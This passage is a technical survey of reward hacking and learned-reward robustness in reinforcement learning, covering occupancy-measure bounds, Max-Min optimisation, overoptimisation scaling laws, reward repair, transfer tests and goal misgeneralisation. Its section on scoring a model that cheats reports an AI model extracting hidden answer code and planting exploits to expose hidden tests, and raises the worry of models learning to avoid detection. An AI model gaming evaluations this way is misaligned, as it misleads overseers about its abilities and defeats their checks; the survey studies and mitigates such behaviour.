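$$r = \frac{30.23}{7.40 \times 5.07} \approx 0.81$$

The hurried policy scores higher than the reference policy under the proxy but has a lower intended return (4 versus 4.5), so this is reward hacking. The two rewards agree on safe deliveries and idling, so their correlation is below 1 only because 1% of trips crash. The speed bonus doesn't affect the correlation because the reference policy never drives fast, so a proxy that gave 1,000 for a fast delivery would have the same correlation.

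Whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. If the robot had started with 39% safe deliveries, 60% idling and 1% crashes, the reference would earn 3.4 and the same hurried policy would not count, although its regret would still be 6. The definition helps decide whether optimisation did more harm than good, but it does not measure how much of the achievable return the policy gives up.

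### A bound from staying close

Hacking under this definition requires the policy to leave the region where the proxy was reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a bound using the occupancy measure, which gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\right]$$

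Averaging the reward over this distribution gives J(π, R), which is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. For the one-step robot it is simply the expected return. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the policy's visits have moved from those of the reference:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Writing R̃ for the proxy, and σ for a reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, the theorem states that

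$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof is short:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the results Z (intended) and Z̃ (proxy).
2. Let D = Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the intended reward does not explain. Under the reference policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
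3. Under the new policy, the mean of D equals the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)·D over all state-action pairs. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the standard deviation of D times √χ².
4. The proxy's gain minus r times the intended gain is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

For careful driving, χ² is 1 and the proxy return rises by 5.05, or 0.995 standard deviations. The theorem guarantees that the intended return rises by at least 3.7, and it actually rises by 5.5. For hurried driving, χ² is infinite because the reference policy never makes a fast delivery, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

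A lower correlation reduces the largest possible guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because it also increases the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the right-hand side cannot exceed √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The second factor is 0.51 at a correlation of 0.81 and 0.15 at 0.3.

Since the intended reward is unavailable in training, they propose maximising the part of the bound that a developer can compute:

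$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Suppose the reference policy makes one fast delivery in 100 trips, in place of idling. Then λ is about 3.03. Careful driving scores 10 − 3.03 = 7.0 and hurried driving scores 10.3 − 9 × 3.03 = −16.9, so the penalty reverses the proxy's ranking of the two.

A policy with a positive bound cannot be hacking, but such a policy may not exist. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

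### Visits and action probabilities

Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities of the two policies in each state:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

This is easier to compute than a divergence between visits, but small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in visits. Suppose a robot drives along a road and may turn, at any step, into a car park it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, a reference policy with a 1% chance of turning in at each step spends half its discounted time in the car park. A policy with a 2% chance spends 66% of its discounted time there, although the KL divergence between their action probabilities on the road is only 0.004.

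Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot rule out hacking in general. For almost any such penalty, they can build an environment where a policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the intended return. Their simulation of insulin treatment shows the same effect. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

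The distinction disappears for a language model that answers a single prompt, because its response does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Chi-squared also grows much faster than KL as a behaviour becomes rarer under the reference policy. If the reference makes one fast delivery in 100 trips, hurried driving has a √χ² of 9 and a KL divergence between visits of 4.3. If it makes one in 10,000, √χ² rises to 90 and the KL divergence only to 8.4. A KL penalty therefore does less than a chi-squared penalty to stop a policy from exploiting something that the reference almost never does.

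### Results in five environments

To apply the penalty in large environments, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's visits from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between them. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Besides traffic and insulin, they tested it on pandemic lockdowns, where the proxy ignores political cost, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the language-model task, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one the proxy. These are the median true returns over five training runs:

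| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

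Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five tasks. The penalty on visits to states brought large gains in the insulin and tomato tasks, where the usual penalty on actions brought little or none. In the pandemic task, all the penalised policies fell far short of training on the true reward, and the best of them (−10.24) used a KL penalty on visits to states. For the language model, the two penalties differ only in whether they use chi-squared or KL, and the gap of 0.13 between their results is smaller than the spread between KL runs.

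The table reports the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer without that reward could not make the same choice, so the results show what each penalty can achieve when well tuned.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but ask which reward would be worst for a given policy, out of all rewards with correlation r to the proxy. They solve this exactly. With the mean and variance of the unknown reward fixed at 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case return is

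$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]^2}$$

where Z̃ is again the rescaled proxy. The difference from the earlier penalty is the subtracted square. Some of the shift in visits is what produces the proxy gain, and the correlation already fixes what that part is worth, so only the rest of the shift is open to an unfavourable reward.

This tightens the bound, raising the guaranteed gain for careful driving from 3.7 to 5.5. The new figure equals the true gain because the reference policy produces only three outcomes and the correlation leaves only two possible rewards, the less favourable of which is the owner's. With more outcomes, the worst case can be very pessimistic. If the reference policy makes one fast delivery in 100 trips, the owner loses 0.6 by switching to hurried driving, but the loss under the worst correlated reward would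 be 33.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on this worst case, a method they call Max-Min, and compared them with ORPO in the same five tasks. Their reference returns differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the figures are not comparable with the previous table. The worst-case returns are in standard deviations of the reward, with the reference policy at 0:

| Task | True return, reference | True return, ORPO | True return, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
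|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five tasks but earns less true return in three of them. Its worst-case returns are all negative, whereas keeping the reference policy would score 0, so training did not come close to the best solution of the Max-Min objective. The evidence that Max-Min policies improve on the reference comes from the researchers' access to the true reward, not from the worst-case guarantee.

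A second version, Linear Max-Min, considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With the proxy's features, its worst-case return was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with the features of the true reward, which include one the proxy lacks, the returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A missing feature weakens this guarantee much as it weakens bounds based on a posterior.

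The method also needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic task, from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy earned more true return than the reference at 0.3 and 0.4, but less at the other seven values. They recommend starting with a moderate value if nothing is known about the correlation.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) had already measured how the two returns separate in language models. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled training data for smaller proxy reward models with the gold model, optimised policies against those proxies, and then scored the policies with the gold model. This made intended scores easy enough to obtain that they could plot how the scores changed as optimisation increased.

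They measured effort as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the initial rise and β the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score.

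Larger policies gained less from optimisation but had similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. This is compatible with the benefit Laidlaw and colleagues found from KL penalties, because a penalty can stop a policy from going past the peak gold score even if it does not raise that peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the second formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when there is no explicit proxy to inspect.

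Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model each response as having an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL budget of K and the data contain M comparisons, they prove that no method can gain more than

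$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reproduces the earlier square-root rise, and the second is a ceiling set by the data. With p = 1, the ceiling is 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so a hundred times more data raises it by only 24%. The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies an increase of about 0.7.

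To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward, and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. It gives developers a rule for when to stop, but does not predict how much they lose by continuing, because the limit describes the best policy that the data allow. The assumption of independent rewards is also a strong simplification, since real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones and may make the same mistake on all of them.

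### Scoring a model that cheats

The same problem affects tests of current AI systems, which use an automated score as a proxy for doing the task properly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

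METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and in others it planted exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how the evaluator scores such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
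|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success measures how well the model obtains the score, which is the proxy return. Counting it as failure comes closer to measuring the intended return but may understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

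The standard rule also counts undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Measuring without an independent score

A developer with no independent intended score can plot only the proxy curve, which cannot reveal hacking. The developer can still measure distance from the reference policy. A large distance indicates that the policy is behaving in ways for which nobody has checked the proxy, but it does not show whether the change is good. For example, when the reference policy makes one fast delivery in 100 trips, careful driving has a √χ² of 1 and hurried driving has 9, while a policy that drove fast without ever crashing would have about 10.

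The chi-squared penalty and the Max-Min method both need the correlation r, and estimating it requires some intended scores. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with the true reward and computing a confidence interval for r. This can fail badly when the errors are rare. A sample of 100 trips by the delivery robot's reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no crash. The two rewards then agree on every trip, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the penalty λ is 0, and training leads to hurried driving.

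When only a few labels are available, it is often better to use them on the trained policy. In 20 trips by the hurried robot, there is an 88% chance of at least one crash. An evaluator can choose which trips to label by looking for behaviour that is much more common than under the reference policy. Evaluators can also use Linear Max-Min, which reports the feature weights under which a policy would do worst. For the Max-Min policy in traffic, almost all the weight fell on the distance between vehicles, so a designer should first check how the proxy treats that distance before using feedback to repair the proxy.

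A second reward model can also serve as a check if training does not optimise it and it does not share the proxy's errors. Laidlaw and colleagues left out training on the "true" reward model in their language-model task because they found that a policy could hack that model too. Combining several reward models gives limited protection. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ensemble raised the language model's true return from 15.97 to 16.12, less than either ORPO or Max-Min did.

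Counts of detected cheating become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It would be more worried about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outside testers cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

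## Retraining, changed environments and noisy feedback

Plotting proxy and intended return against effort tracks one policy during one training run. It does not show whether the finished reward would work for a new policy, in a new environment, or if the people giving feedback had made more mistakes. An evaluator can test each case by changing that one condition and scoring the result by the intended reward, but has to know the intended reward to do so. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from simulators.

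### Training a new policy on a finished reward

In preference learning, the reward usually develops together with a policy, called the sampler, that produces the clips for people to compare. Researchers have mostly reported how well the sampler does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead freeze the finished reward, train a randomly initialised policy on it (the relearner), and score that policy by the intended reward. A natural summary is the gap

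$$V_R^{\text{sampler}} - V_R^{\text{relearner}}$$

averaged over several relearners with different random seeds.

Suppose a delivery robot's learned reward is correct for everything the sampler did, but gives 30 for driving into a canal, which the sampler never tried. The sampler still earns the owner 10 per trip. A new robot that begins by driving at random may find the canal and prefer it to delivering. A large gap between what the sampler and the new robot earn the owner suggests that the learned reward worked only with the sampler's training history. The new robot may also have trained badly, which the evaluator can check by training the same learner on the intended reward.

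McKinney and colleagues accept that a developer who needs only the sampler can keep it and discard the reward. But retraining matters to anyone who wants to use the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

Their continuous-control experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 2,000 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning, with five relearners per run. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so a developer who chose a reward by the sampler's return would have picked one of the worst for retraining.

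This is probably because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good clips. The 1-million-step data covered the whole range of performance, while the 8-million-step data contained few clips of the poor and middling behaviour that every new policy starts with. McKinney and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the improvement was not visible in their returns.

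Samplers seldom visited the outer room, and the network's output there was largely arbitrary. Suppose its errors in the 200 or so outer cells are independent and centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest error would be about 13.7 on average, more than the best true reward of 10. Averaging the outputs of five independent networks would reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 and the largest error to about 6.1, so the outer room would no longer look better than the inner one. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks share.

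Longer sampler training does not always harm the relearners. In a 10 × 10 grid with one rewarded corner, they did not get noticeably worse, even though the EPIC distance to the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. All three tasks have simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that averaging networks or training the sampler less would help at larger scale.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

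A designer's proxy reward may be wrong about only a few transitions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction g to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy.
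3. Ask people to compare trajectories, one from each policy.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

The correction minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises changes to the reward where the original proxy already ranks a pair of trajectories as the person does. Where the proxy ranks a pair incorrectly, the third penalises changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other trajectory. This suits proxies that assign too much reward to bad behaviour. Both penalties weaken over the rounds, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

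Repairing a proxy reward can fix behaviour in the environment where people made the comparisons while leaving most of the original error in place. In the earlier comparison of 100 careful trips with 100 hurried ones, the delivery robot's proxy wrongly ranks the hurried trips higher, by 1,030 to 1,000. Lowering the reward for a crash from −5 to −9 cuts the hurried total to 990, which corrects the ranking. On the quiet street, where hurrying causes one crash in 100 trips, the repaired reward gives hurried driving 1,179, so the robot hurries again, although the owner would still prefer careful driving.

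Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks described in the previous section. With the comparisons available, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. Across nine random seeds, it was significantly better than each alternative at some stage in every task except traffic. PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one. It did worse with a random proxy than with a sensible one, and in the tomato task it failed to recover near-optimal behaviour from the random proxy.

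They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are error-free and based on regret, and that every trajectory one policy can produce is compared with every trajectory the other can produce. The policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has no regret under that reward, so its trajectories never rank below the reference policy's. The person's preferences match the repaired reward on all the comparisons, so the person never ranks the reference policy's trajectories higher either.

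The paper repeats McKinney and colleagues' retraining test with three seeds and then continues training beyond the number of steps used during repair:

| Task | New policy after the usual training | After longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Near-optimal | No worse |
| Pandemic | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin | Near-optimal | Eventually worse |

PBRR passes the retraining test in these three tasks, but the insulin result shows that a reward can pass and still be unsafe to optimise indefinitely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible if the training algorithm is also the same, but a more efficient algorithm might reach the harmful behaviour in fewer steps, and a developer without the intended reward would not see the decline begin.

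### Moving a learned reward to new dynamics

To test transfer, an evaluator learns a reward in a source environment and uses it to train a new policy in a target environment with different dynamics. The evaluator then compares this policy's return under the true reward with that of a policy trained on the true reward in the target environment. If the first policy's return is lower, the learned reward may reflect the source environment as well as the goal.

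Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how potential-based shaping can become harmful when the dynamics change. If the learned reward depends only on the state and action, it still credits an action for the state it led to under the old dynamics. Shaping remains harmless when the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

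In the earlier bridge example, the bridge has a potential of 5 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the robot reaches the bridge by driving north, so a state-action reward gives 4.5 for "north" at the depot. A flood then blocks that road, so driving north leaves the robot at the depot. A road to the east, once a dead end, now leads to the bridge. Under the learned reward, driving north forever returns 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, while delivering by the eastern road returns only 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot keeps driving north and never delivers.

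Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. The classifier's probability that a transition came from the expert is

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

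The term h absorbs the shaping, and the evaluator keeps only g for use in the new environment. At the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a technical condition on how states connect holds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

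That assumption excludes an owner who cares about actions themselves, such as how hard the robot brakes. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider it too strict in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They learn a representation of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible, and report higher returns than earlier adversarial methods in four simulated transfer tasks.

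Collecting demonstrations under several dynamics is another way to separate the goal from the environment. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses the environments that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics, whose rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, active selection substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

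### Learned rewards and copied policies side by side

Direct imitation copies the demonstrator's behaviour without producing a reward for later training. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, compared two imitation methods (DAC and OPOLO) with three that learn rewards from demonstrations. The targets were a maze with its barrier moved to the other side, and a four-legged "ant" with either doubled legs or two shortened front legs. These are the average intended returns over five seeds:

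| Method | What transfers | Moved barrier | Long-legged ant | Short-legged ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Policy | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| OPOLO | Policy | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |
| AIRL | Reward | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| f-IRL | Reward | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL | Reward | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| True reward | Reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

The copied policies had learned to move an ordinary ant and could not move either altered ant forward. Two of the reward-learning methods did much better with the altered ants, partly because a reward lets the agent practise in its new body, while the copied policies had no further training. In the maze, however, f-IRL did far worse than either copied policy, so having a reward to retrain on does not guarantee better transfer.

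Hoshino and colleagues describe the results of their method, OPIRL, on the ants as near-optimal. That description fits the short-legged ant, where OPIRL reached 85% of the return from training on the true reward, but not the long-legged one, where it reached only 37%, with a very wide spread. AIRL had performed badly in the source tasks too, which Hoshino and colleagues attribute to the limit of 1 million steps, so its rewards may have been poor before the environment changed. Fu and colleagues had reported optimal or near-optimal transfer with their state-only version of AIRL.

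In the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the reward learned from preference comparisons still trained good policies after the wall moved, while the two AIRL rewards learned from demonstrations did not. That result covers one maze and one family of demonstration methods. Neither experiment compared all three approaches on the same test or added mistakes to the feedback.

### Which changes break an imitated policy

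A single transfer score does not identify the change that caused a failure. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) therefore varies one aspect of a task at a time. A simulated robot with a gripper performs tasks such as pushing a block into a corner or sorting blocks by colour. All the demonstrations come from one fixed starting arrangement. The test variants shift the objects slightly (jitter), rearrange them completely (layout), or change their colour, shape or number. Another changes friction and motor strength, and the last combines every change that applies to the task.

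Each run gets a score from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstration. The benchmark's results include behavioural cloning, which predicts the demonstrator's action in each state, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to fool a classifier. Each method had ten demonstrations per task and five training runs:

| Variant | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
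|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.60 |

GAIL is better in the original arrangement but worse when colours change, so the choice of method depends on which changes the developer expects. The averages combine easy and hard tasks, and some tasks lack some variants, so small differences between rows mean little. The drop when the layout changes is far too large to be explained by these differences in tasks and variants. In one task the robot made nearly the same forward arc wherever it started, which suggests it had learned a movement instead of a goal.

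Common remedies had mixed effects. Showing the robot a view centred on itself, rather than a fixed view of the workspace, raised GAIL's layout score from 0.03 to 0.22 but lowered its colour score from 0.39 to 0.27. A developer who looked only at an overall average would miss this trade-off. Training GAIL on all the tasks together cut its score in the original arrangement from 0.72 to 0.37.

### A wrong reward that still trains good policies

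A learned reward function can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward network on a grid world with one goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. A map of which pixels most affected the output suggested that the network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Both rules give the same reward in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

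Michaud and colleagues checked this with artificial images. When they removed the goal block, the network output a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. It output about 0 when the agent had just reached the goal block but a second block had been added. They then trained policies in a world with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so goals still had the highest reward. The policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

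They point out that this luck would not hold if the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched. An agent following the learned reward would go to that object, and its true return would be 0. They did not test this, but it follows directly from the rule the network had learned.

Their Atari experiments show why a transfer test needs a control. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the reward network relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display reduced the return of policies trained on the learned reward from 712 to 540, but it also reduced the return of policies trained on the true reward from 1,746 to 934. Policies trained on the learned reward therefore achieved 41% of the true-reward return with the display and 58% without it, so the raw drop of 172 points is not evidence that the learned reward had become less useful.

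### The right reward and the wrong goal

Policies can also fail to transfer when the reward is correct. In the CoinRun experiment mentioned at the start, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), agents earned 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. When the coin was placed randomly, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

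Langosco and colleagues count two kinds of failure separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its skill, while one that reaches the end without the coin has kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. They also calculate how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, since those hits would otherwise count as success.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires a low test reward and, on average over the policy's trajectories,

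$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if some reward, not necessarily the intended one, guides the behaviour. The right side is its probability if the policy is a mechanism with no goal. Both probabilities depend on prior assumptions about which rewards and mechanisms are likely. Langosco and colleagues compute the probabilities explicitly only in a grid world.

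In other tasks, agents learned different substitutes for the goal. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Agents rewarded only for opening chests were trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests. Marklund and colleagues had traced a similar confusion of means and ends to a faulty proxy, but these agents were trained with the correct reward.

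Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze with cheese as the goal, however, agents continued to rely on the cheese's usual location until the area where it could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on the test levels without seeing any rewards there. Unlike the agents in the original test, that agent had access to the new conditions.

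When a policy fails in a changed environment, an evaluator can check whether the policy or the reward is at fault by training a new policy there on the same reward. In CoinRun, the same reward produces coin-seeking agents when the coin's position varies during training, so the fault was in the original policy. With Michaud and colleagues' goal-removing object, retraining would teach the agent to seek the object, so the fault would be in the reward.

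### Teachers who make mistakes

To test the effect of bad feedback, researchers replace the human judge with a program that knows the true reward and makes controlled errors. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, provides several such teachers. They build on an extended Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t - r^2_t)\right)}$$

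where H is the length of the clips, β is the teacher's reliability, and γ here determines how much the teacher remembers of earlier steps. With γ = 1 all steps count equally, and with a smaller γ the teacher is short-sighted and judges mainly by how a clip ends. A mistaken teacher reverses an answer with a fixed probability ε, and a skipping teacher gives no answer when both clips are poor. McKinney and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that preference methods may do badly when feedback does not match their model of human choice.

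These faults cause different kinds of damage. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot, who knows the crash rates for careful and hurried driving, compares the two 11 times, and the robot adopts whichever the owner chooses more often. Each choice is independently wrong with probability ε.

| Error rate ε | Chance that the robot hurries | Expected intended return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 10.0 |
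| 20% | 1.2% | 9.9 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 9.5 |
| 40% | 25% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.0 |

The curve is nearly flat at first and then steepens, so testing a method at a 10% error rate gives little idea of how it will do at 40%. More answers also help against random mistakes. At a 40% error rate, 101 answers reduce the chance of hurrying from 25% to about 2%, so a comparison of two methods should use the same number of answers at every error rate.

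Collecting more answers does not correct a short-sighted teacher's bias. For example, one three-step trip might scrape a parked car in its first step, for −6, and end with a delivery worth 10, while another avoids the scrape but ends with a late delivery worth 8. The true totals are 4 and 8. With γ = 0.5, the teacher values the trips at 0.25 × (−6) + 10 = 8.5 and 8, and so tends to prefer the one with the scrape however often the question is repeated. A teacher who skips questions leaves gaps in the data. If nobody compares parking with crashing, the reward model has no direct evidence about which is worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a similar shortage of poor clips caused the HalfCheetah relearners to fail.

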